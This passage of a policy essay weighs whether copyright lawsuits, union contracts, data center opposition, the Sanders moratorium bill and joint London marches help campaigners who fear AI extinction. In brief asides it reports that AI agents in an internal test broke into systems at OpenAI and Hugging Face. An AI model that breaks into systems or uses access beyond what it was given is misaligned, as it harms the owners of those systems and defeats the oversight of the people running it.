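The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case that Alsup heard. Its lead plaintiff, the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued with two other authors in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over a library of more than 7 million pirated books, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages on that scale could have ruined the company. The two sides settled instead for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.

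For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a securities filing:

$1.5 billion ÷ $17 billion ≈ 9%

The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's sales. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, nearly a hundred times the settlement. It had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing.

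The settlement was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company agreed to it. It exceeded the $1.4 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2025. Frontier companies have been growing extremely fast, and a penalty based on past copying does not grow with them.

The delay was roughly three weeks at most. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. If the whole settlement had come out of this budget, Anthropic would have spent 8% less on computing, which would have set it back about three weeks at the rate the budget was growing. The real delay was surely shorter, since the company had plenty of other money.

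Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors does not make the next model much more expensive to train. It covers only what Anthropic did up to August 25, 2025. The company must destroy the pirated files, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports, but it keeps the models. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and Judge Alsup held that this was fair use, according to Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Under that ruling, a company can lawfully train on a book for the price of a copy, so it has little reason to slow down.

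### When copyright would really bite

The OpenAI case could cost much more. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the Anthropic settlement's rate per book, OpenAI would owe about $32 billion. At the legal maximum, which is $150,000 per work according to City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, it would owe $1.6 trillion.

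Nobody is likely to collect $1.6 trillion, and the allies' interests differ here. An extinction-risk advocate might be delighted to see a frontier company go bankrupt, but a plaintiff who wants to be paid needs the company to survive, and the lawyers in a class action are supposed to get money for their clients. Plaintiffs and the company therefore have good reason to settle for an amount the company can afford, as they did in *Bartz*.

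Lawsuits might also slow the companies by scaring investors. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told City AM that unresolved copyright claims are a central risk for AI companies going public, because the possible cost is hard to estimate. But investors knew about the claims while Anthropic was building up its $146.6 billion, so the effect can't have been very large.

A court order to stop could affect an AI company more than an award of damages. In October 2026 the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for $48.6 million, a small sum for the company. They also asked for the destruction of any unauthorized copies retained in the model's weights. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) observes that an order extending to the weights would be a remarkable remedy. If complying meant retraining the model, it could cost far more than the damages.

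A ruling that training always requires permission would restrict AI companies even more. Sag (2026), a law professor who thinks training is fair use, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. He expects deals for valuable collections such as Reddit, but sees no prospect of a market in the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) needed for the most advanced models. If he is right and courts require permission anyway, American companies could not lawfully train frontier models as they do now. The US Department of Justice takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, but tells the court that requiring it would "at least hamper innovation". People who want to slow AI hope for that result, but the department is arguing for one side and has reason to stress the damage.

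Such a ruling probably would not stand for long. According to the same filing, the president has asked Congress to consider collective licensing, in which companies pay into a common pool for everyone's work. Depending on how Congress designed the scheme, owners might lose the power to refuse, and developers could then train on their work for a fee. The department also warns that developers in countries with weaker copyright enforcement could continue training. Moving abroad does not fully protect a developer from lawsuits, however. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court held that it could hear a news agency's case against OpenAI even though the company's servers are outside India, but it refused to restrain the company in the meantime, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026).

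### Harmless targets and powerful survivors

Some people who worry about extinction oppose this alliance, partly because they think it targets the wrong systems. The defendants in the copyright suits include the image-generation companies Midjourney and Stability AI and the music-generation companies Suno and Udio, and hardly anyone thinks that a program for making pictures or songs could cause human extinction. If the copyright owners won all of those cases, the most capable general models would be just as dangerous as before.

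Because all these cases raise similar legal questions, a victory over an image generator could help in a case against OpenAI, but a ruling in favor of one AI company could also help others. After the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic's deputy general counsel cited Alsup's "landmark ruling" that training on books is fair use. Although the authors were paid, the company can still cite that ruling against future plaintiffs. Copyright owners may also prefer to do business with AI companies once the owners are in a position to bargain. By the end of August, two of the three record companies suing Udio's maker had settled, and so had one of the three suing Suno.

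A more serious objection is that licensing favors large firms. The US Department of Justice predicts that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay, leaving them with an oligopoly. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers, according to the founder of a licensing coalition quoted by Digiday. Independent groups such as EleutherAI, which builds and studies open models, depend on datasets that anyone can use. These groups are far behind the frontier, and some do AI safety research.

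An extinction-risk advocate could answer that frontier training is already limited to a few rich companies, and that a few companies are easier to inspect than hundreds. But licensing would still be a poor bargain if it changed only the price of data.

A licensing fee would shut out universities and open research groups, while the companies closest to superintelligence would pay it and continue their work. Left populists would have even more reason to dislike that result.

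Lawsuits over song lyrics could also alienate the company employees whom Stop the AI Race hopes to win over, who may see them as harassment. People who favor the suits answer that years of friendly relations did not persuade any company to slow down. Well over a hundred copyright suits were under way when employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, so the suits evidently didn't put everyone off. But extinction-risk advocates had not brought those suits, and employees might react differently if they had.

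Some supporters of the alliance say critics misjudge what creators want. They say artists want companies to ask before training on their work, and that many would refuse at any price. The *Bartz* settlement is only weak evidence either way. Owners have claimed payment for 91% of the books, and only about 350 authors opted out, some of them hoping to win more. That suggests most will take money for copying that has already happened, but it doesn't show that they would have agreed to it beforehand.

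### What unions bargain for

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are labor's best-known victory over AI, though writers and actors were also striking for higher pay and better payments from streaming. According to Understanding AI's summary of the AI terms, actors won pay for digital replicas of themselves and control over them. Under the writers' contract, studios may not make writers rewrite AI-generated scripts, a job that would pay less than original work, or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees.

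The strikers won protections on consent, pay and credit, none of which slows the development of AI. The contracts bind film and television studios, not AI developers such as OpenAI. They govern how employers use finished models and do not limit the capabilities of future ones. Training data is the input that matters most to the theory, but the Writers Guild only reserved the right to argue later that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful.

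Other union demands are similar. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published a list of AI priorities that included stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work, transparency and copyright protection. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give people legal control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, supported California bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The Teamsters' demand comes closest to a prohibition, because a truck that still needs a driver saves its owner little money. Union activists have also helped to slow the arrival of self-driving cars in Boston. But most extinction-risk advocates would not try to restrict specialized systems such as self-driving trucks.

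A union contract that permits AI on certain terms differs from a pause because the employer can use AI once it meets those terms, and the union has told its members that the deal is fair. A pause stops training until someone meets a safety condition, and no payment can restart it. A contract can also give workers a stake in the technology, since an actor who earns money from a digital replica loses some income if the studio stops using it.

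Union contracts that limit AI use could in principle slow frontier AI development by shrinking the market for AI, but they would have to cover a very large part of the economy. According to Financial Express, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. A contract with a film studio also has no effect on the use of AI in AI research, the use that frightens extinction-risk advocates most. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026.

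Unions have helped extinction-risk advocates more by supporting legislation and public statements than through their own contracts. SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, California's frontier AI safety bill, in 2024, and several unions signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Which demands really overlap

One way to test whether a demand from creators or unions would help prevent extinction is to imagine that AI companies agree to it. Companies that paid every author, credited every screenwriter and asked every actor before making a replica could still train more powerful models. These demands seem to overlap with the aims of extinction-risk advocates mainly because the companies resist them, so the overlap would end if the companies agreed.

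A right to refuse training use is different, provided that courts enforce it by stopping the training or ordering the company to destroy the model. If enough owners refused, companies could not get around the refusals by paying, which is the strongest reason for PauseAI to list a ban on training with copyrighted material among its measures. Unions and extinction-risk advocates also share an interest in whistleblower protection, which unions want for workers in general and advocates need so that people inside AI companies can report what a new model can do.

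A serious drawback of the right to refuse, however, is that it depends on whose work a company copied, not on how dangerous the model is. It would outlaw a small program trained on a few thousand illustrations without permission but allow a frontier model trained entirely on licensed text, purchased books and the company's own data.

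## Opposition to data centers as a shared demand

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The data centers that house them need land, a great deal of electricity and usually the approval of a local board, whose meetings nearby residents can attend. Data centers are the one thing a frontier company needs that ordinary voters already know how to block. A township can refuse to rezone land for them, though it can't cap training compute or rule on fair use.

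### From planning meetings to the ballot

In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. The commission usually drew an audience of about three, and this meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township imposed a six-month moratorium in November and the developer later withdrew, according to Understanding AI. A local organizer described a crowd of goths with nose rings and grandmothers with walkers, and insisted that the opposition was not political.

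Heatmap, which tracks energy projects, found that developers cancelled at least 25 data centers in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024. The 25 would have drawn 4.7 gigawatts of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Understanding AI reports that Heatmap found 40% of the projects that met local opposition were cancelled. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* makes the weaker claim that about 99 proposed projects face opposition and up to 40% of them are at risk. Both percentages exclude the many projects that met no opposition.

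Counts that include delays are much larger. Local opposition helped stall or block at least 48 projects worth about $156 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. In the first three months of 2026, opponents delayed or stopped at least 75 projects worth over $130 billion, according to the research firm Data Center Watch, cited in Fortune (2026). These figures are what companies planned to spend, not what they lost. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that developers usually cancel while they are still buying land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases it describes from early 2026, they had built nothing.

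On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. The campaigners won even though technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to one opposition group's estimate.

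Few of these measures ban data centers outright. The one in Hubbard, Ohio, covers every new data center in the city, but most of the Ohio proposals apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts, and several in Maine are temporary pauses, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review, which advises developers, expects approved sites to become more valuable because their owners will face less new competition.

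States have moved more cautiously. Maine's legislature voted in April to halt permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one popular project. New York has paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

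The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on data centers before Senator Bernie Sanders did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sanders introduced a moratorium bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center. Its broad definition includes any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts, whatever its purpose, whose equipment is dense enough to need 20 kilowatts per server rack or liquid cooling. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but the bill sets no fines.

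The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that meet these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public.
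- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies, create union jobs and go ahead only if the affected communities can approve or reject them.
- One of the new laws expressly ends the moratorium.

In practice, only the last condition would be binding, because a later Congress could amend the law to end the moratorium without meeting the others.

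The bill's reasons come largely from AI executives and extinction-risk advocates. Its findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, a long passage from the 2023 pause letter, and the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Predictions of job losses take up the most space, and the findings also include a warning from Oracle's Larry Ellison about constant surveillance. The only environmental item is about the electricity that a Meta site in Louisiana will use, and the findings do not mention water.

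Supporters have presented the bill differently. In June, the summary in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability", although the text of the House bill kept the original words. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for people to send their representatives in support of the bill, covers water, energy bills, climate and disruption to communities, but not extinction. At a press conference the group hosted on November 17, Representative Chellie Pingree said data centers were straining the grid and "dirtying our air and water", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

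The safety condition has a serious gap for extinction risk because it covers product releases but not training. A company could train a superintelligence and use it internally without releasing anything. The AI agents that compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test.

### Would it slow frontier AI?

Local campaigns on their own have barely reduced total computing capacity. The power that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used is a little over 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, which add up to 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Suppose that those 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the total, never get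 built, and that capacity doubles every year. The time lost is then

log₂(1 ÷ 0.94) ≈ 0.09 years,

or about a month.

Even that is probably too high, because developers can move projects elsewhere. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north, in Stokes County. Texas had many planned projects and no cancellations linked to local opposition in 2025. Frontier training is also the easiest work to move, since it doesn't need to be near users the way a chatbot does to answer quickly. Supporters of a moratorium accept much of this. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites developers' moves to neighboring districts as a reason for a federal ban.

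A federal ban would leave developers nowhere in the country to move to and would stop work on sites already under construction, including much of the capacity due by 2027. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for technology users, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that companies would build abroad instead. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. OpenAI has already announced a gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates.

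Singapore is not a very good comparison, because it is a small island with neighbors willing to host data centers and no control over the supply of chips. The American bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so read literally, the bill would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. But most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and the ban would work only if the Commerce Department applied it to foreign-made products that rely on American technology. Purser also warns that long-lasting export controls encourage other countries to make their own chips. Still, if the controls held for a few years, the bill would limit computing worldwide far more than its critics acknowledge.

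Existing data centers would keep running, but the ban on upgrades would stop companies from putting newer chips in them. Companies could still move chips from serving customers to training, and find ways to train better models with the computing power they have. Some extinction-risk advocates think that even a year-long freeze would delay frontier AI by only months. A longer freeze would have more effect, since each generation of frontier models has generally needed much more computation than the one before.

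The bill would also stop a lot that is unrelated to frontier AI. According to Purser, AI made up about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and the bill's second definition would cover large sites built for ordinary cloud computing. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times in March that data centers support telehealth, banking and air travel, and that a moratorium would slow critical services. The group has an obvious interest in making that argument, and existing services would not shut down. But a hospital that needed more capacity would have to compete with AI companies for what remained, and frontier companies can usually pay more.

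Local bans do very little to prevent extinction. A federal moratorium with working export controls would probably slow frontier training, but it would restrict many harmless uses first and leave the most dangerous activity, training at the largest existing sites, legal.

### A moratorium as a bargaining chip

The bill might be worth supporting even if construction never stopped, because companies want to build and the threat of a halt could persuade them to accept rules they would otherwise fight. Understanding AI suggests that a moratorium would give local opponents the reprieve they want and give advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights leverage over what comes next. Frank Pallone, who is likely to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made this threat in July 2026 when he called for guardrails on the technology or a halt to construction (Siegel 2026, *Pallone plots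 data center crackdown*).

The threat of a data center moratorium has become more credible since March, when most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed at the time with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's warning that a moratorium amounted to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Since then, Democrats have won both houses of Congress. After the midterms, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). But President Trump wants more data centers and could veto any bill.

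A bigger difficulty is that the industry can choose which of its opponents to satisfy, and some are much easier to satisfy than others. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would tell state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require data centers to have their own power source. Either measure could address a family's complaint about its electricity bill without limiting what the data center does.

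Many of the moratorium's supporters could reasonably stop campaigning at that point. Extinction-risk advocates would still have reason to continue, but they would have lost most of their allies. To gain anything from the bargain, they would need the bill itself to include a condition about training, and enough supporters who would refuse to lift the moratorium until that condition was met. Sanders's bill has no such condition, and the people who fill planning meetings have given little sign that they would insist on one.

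### How extinction-risk advocates responded

The bill divided extinction-risk advocates. Four days before Sanders introduced it, Michaël Trazzi and others at the first Stop the AI Race march were telling each other that "we have Bernie on our side". Those who welcomed the moratorium generally admitted that it was tiny compared with the problem, but they valued having a senator argue in public that the country should give up some economic growth to make extinction less likely. Some had also feared that the right would favor building AI whatever the risk while the left dismissed extinction as science fiction, and Sanders made that outcome less likely.

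Opponents of the bill argued that a ban on buildings would look like environmental politics whatever its sponsor intended, and that the technology industry's allies could then dismiss every later proposal to limit computing on the same grounds. They also objected that a halt in the United States alone would not slow China. They preferred to spend their political effort on an international treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring how data centers are used.

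The fear of a partisan label is only partly justified, because opposition to data centers crosses party lines more easily than the House bill does. Most of the cancellations in 2025 were in states that Trump carried in 2024, and Hawley is a Republican. But all nine original cosponsors of the bill were Democrats, and most Republicans would find its conditions about union jobs and shared wealth hard to accept.

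Purser argues that the bill makes Congress less likely to solve safety, job loss or electricity costs by trying to solve them all together. A reader who replied in Asterisk saw the combination as an advantage, because people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to a warning about AI risk from someone who takes their concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, in which socialists work with property-rights libertarians who can't stand them. The comparison is partly fair, but both of those groups want more homes, while someone who opposes one data center may be content for it to be built in the next county.

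### The water complaint

Many extinction-risk advocates believe that their allies' favorite argument against data centers, that they use too much water, is exaggerated. According to Heatmap, press reports cite water more often than any other reason for local opposition. Understanding AI argues that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. But AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reports that a single data center can use as much water as a city of 50,000 people, and a speaker in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* accuses the industry of campaigning to play down harms that are "very serious".

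Water use can be a valid objection to a particular data center and still be a poor reason for a national ban. Food & Water Watch warns in its letter that AI in the United States could consume more water than 18.5 million households. That is about one household in seven, but homes account for only a small part of the country's water use, most of which goes to power stations and farms. Even on the critics' own projection, AI would not drain the country. But a data center that used as much water as AI Now's example would use several times as much as all the residents of a township the size of Howell, which has around 8,000 people.

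Sanders often puts the arguments side by side. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from his office, has a passage about AI "diverting scarce water" just before Hinton's warning about extinction. An extinction-risk advocate who agrees with one argument and doubts the other has to decide what, if anything, to say about the one they doubt.

It is often reasonable for coalition members to stay silent when they disagree with an ally's arguments. People who march for the same measure aren't endorsing each other's reasons, and no coalition could survive if its members corrected every speech. Extinction-risk advocates would want the same silence from their allies, since many data center opponents think superintelligence is a sales pitch and could say so at a joint press conference.

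Signing a letter about "guzzling water" is harder to defend than tolerating the claim from allies, because the signer is making the argument. Extinction-risk advocates risk more credibility this way than most campaigners, because they ask the public to believe technical claims about AI that hardly anyone can check. A journalist who catches them repeating a bad number about water has good reason to doubt their numbers about extinction. A sensible rule would be to let allies make their own case, decline to repeat claims one doesn't believe, and answer honestly when asked. Advocates can also talk about data centers' electricity use, where the complaint is better founded.

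The water argument also has a practical weakness, because a developer can address it by using less water. One of the measures Kansas voters adopted in November imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A company whose cooling system stayed under that limit could build there and train any AI model it wanted.

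## Joint protest marches

An ally's weak arguments are harder to ignore at a joint march, where the ally may be speaking to the crowd. PauseAI took that risk in London on February 28, 2026, when it marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly against the harm AI is already doing. By the end of the year the two groups were holding separate marches two weeks apart.

### Two groups, two sign-up pages

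According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. Lurken saw merit on both sides of the quarrel between extinction-risk advocates and AI ethics campaigners, and wanted them to work together. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, had found that most people in AI safety liked such coalitions in theory but had misgivings once they had to work with groups that did not emphasize extinction.

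Miller responded by keeping the groups visibly apart. He explained in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that PauseAI had its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier development. On that page, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause in principle, meaning the company would stop if every other developer stopped too and independent auditors checked. PauseAI considered Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already persuaded.

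On the other sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people advised by experts would decide how the country uses AI. The group blamed a few tech companies for stripping people's lives of creativity and security, and did not mention extinction there.

The two demands don't conflict, but neither implies the other, since a citizens' assembly might well vote against a pause. Nobody had to accept both to march, so this was not bundling. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the campaigners afterwards urged the government to back both the assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, which weakened the separation.

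Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly after the march. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), far more than any other estimate. It is also unclear how many people came to support each group. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the branch's work, the organizers say that PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers. A reader pointed out that this would mean only about 150 people had come to ask for a pause. The organizers thought that was too low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both. Another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Even 150 would be many more than the few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer, but how much of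 the growth came from the coalition is unknown.

### Did the march serve PauseAI's cause?

The speeches covered many subjects. Outside Google DeepMind, PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". His colleague Irina Tavera talked about autonomous weapons and compared AI to the dawn of nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Another speaker complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centers. In the crowd, Transformer's reporter often heard about data centers and water, and met an illustrator who had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything".

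One first-time protester later published an account of the march. The protester expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. About half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. The protester happily chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", didn't join in with "Stop the slop!", and was angry at a chant that told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. The protester thought most of the speeches were poor, and that their few references to extinction got lost in a general left-wing hostility to big tech. The protester suspected that the other groups had picked most of the speakers, who influence the tone of a march more than the people walking in it do. The protester still felt well disposed toward PauseAI, but would probably skip another protest it held with a group the protester disliked.

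The assembly went much the same way. People sat at a dozen or so tables, discussed what worried them about AI, and chose someone to report to the room. At the marcher's table, three of the six people worried mostly about extinction. That table's report listed extinction first and then many other concerns, as did the assembly's final summary. The person reporting for another table said everyone there agreed only that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

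When people with different priorities write a list together, each concern tends to get one line, whether half the group cares about it or only one person does. This can happen without any hostility toward extinction-risk advocates. The marcher admitted that giving extinction as much weight as everything else combined would have felt rude, even though it would have accurately reflected the group's priorities. An advocate who wants a different result has to volunteer to write the summary and be willing to seem rude.

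People outside the march could also get a different message from the one PauseAI intended. A lawyer who saw it go by asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer what the marchers wanted and what they feared most. The volunteer thought first of warfare and surveillance but found them hard to explain to a stranger, so talked about the energy and water that data centers use. In their account, the volunteer used PauseAI's word and described the march as a request for a pause, but the pause was meant to give the public time to decide what AI is for, and the volunteer never mentioned human extinction.

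PauseAI volunteers who replied to the first-time marcher mostly accepted the description but disputed its importance. A full-time volunteer argued that the march was for journalists, politicians and a public that had hardly thought about superintelligence, and that diluting the message had done little harm. Another marcher had started a chant about everyone dying if anyone builds it, and thought that alone justified the trip. Speakers can evidently stray from the subject at PauseAI's own events too. Someone else recalled that at its March 2024 protest outside OpenAI, the most gifted speaker condemned the AI companies over violence against Palestinians.

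The marcher had planned to judge the day partly by whether journalists wrote about extinction or about billionaires. By that measure, PauseAI seems to have done better in the press than at the march itself. Its press release put the pause first. In November, both News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak were still describing the February march as a demand for chief executives to support a pause, in nearly the same words as the release. Two articles are a small sample, and Transformer focused more on the coalition itself, but they suggest that a separate demand with its own press release can matter more than who speaks at the march.

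### Three later marches

Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march in March 2026, with the single demand that each company commit to pausing if the others do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke for people who know that GPUs are the chips used to train AI. The speakers included Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. Yet an AI-generated picture of the protest showed a woman with a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. People who weren't there may assume that a protest against AI is about jobs, whatever its organizers demand.

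The marches make a narrow demand and are open to people with different concerns. An appeal to AI company employees before the July march warned that some marchers would care about water or child safety, and that others might shout "Quit Your Job". It asked employees to come anyway, because they can tell the public "I'm building this and I want to slow down", which a nurse or an artist can't. This is a good reason to choose a demand that employees can support, but the benefit depends on employees attending.

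PauseAI UK made the purpose of its next big march much clearer. Miller called it the March Against AI Extinction. By early November, 829 people had signed up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 458*, and the organizers were aiming for at least 1,000. On November 21 they walked from near the BBC's offices in central London to Downing Street. A News and Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of marchers, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000. Placards read "AI is an extinction threat" and "Just don't build AGI". The three marchers whom Yeni Şafak quoted all talked about superintelligence or human extinction, and one distinguished that danger from cybersecurity.

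Two weeks later, on December 5, Pull the Plug led its own march through much the same area. More than 30 organizations took part, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). People who registered through the group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* could choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Some marchers had come from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, and there were giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. A spokesperson told reporters that the marchers wanted "people-led regulation", according to A News. The group's appeal, *Let People Control AI*, covered misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, strained public services and environmental damage, but not extinction, though one banner at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us".

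Reports also put this crowd in the hundreds. The counts are too rough to show whether the coalition of more than 30 organizations drew more people than PauseAI did with its single message about extinction. PauseAI's march might also have been much smaller in a year with less helpful news. That September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days.

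Still, the turnout at the November march is evidence against one argument for breadth. In April, Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that extinction talk among rich San Francisco tech workers was "not the message" that would bring hundreds of people to a protest. The November march had extinction in its name, and hundreds of people came.

### Why the London groups marched separately

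Neither group seems to have explained in public why it held its own march, and there may have been no quarrel. PauseAI UK had been planning a bigger protest of its own since the spring. It called the February march a great success, and in the same review said it wanted to hold a conference within about six months and use the sign-ups to fill a protest at least twice as large. It also said it sticks to one issue because people alarmed by AI look for a group that wants to pause it, and PauseAI's name brings them to its website. A march for every complaint about AI would give up some of that advantage. By November PauseAI had enough new recruits to hold a large march without a partner. Pull the Plug had invited "any and all organisations" to march in December.

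The groups disagree about tactics. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report from the autumn, describes four Pull the Plug activists interrupting a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the room. In September another member had climbed on a chair at an AI conference to make a speech, and the video got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Fournes told the Guardian that direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because it provokes "an immune response" from the rest of society and lets AI companies call the whole movement criminal.

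That could explain the separate marches, but he was talking about direct action in general, including climate protesters who glue themselves to roads. He did not say that PauseAI would refuse to march with Pull the Plug. Members of the two groups still share some fears. One of the four activists at the dinner, a 28-year-old bartender, had joined Pull the Plug after hearing about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and about Coxon's warning. The known facts are at least as consistent with the groups having different plans as with a falling-out.

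### What militants do to moderates

Fournes's fear concerns what sociologists call the *radical flank effect*, the effect of a movement's militants on support for its moderates. Militants might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make everyone in the movement look dangerous.

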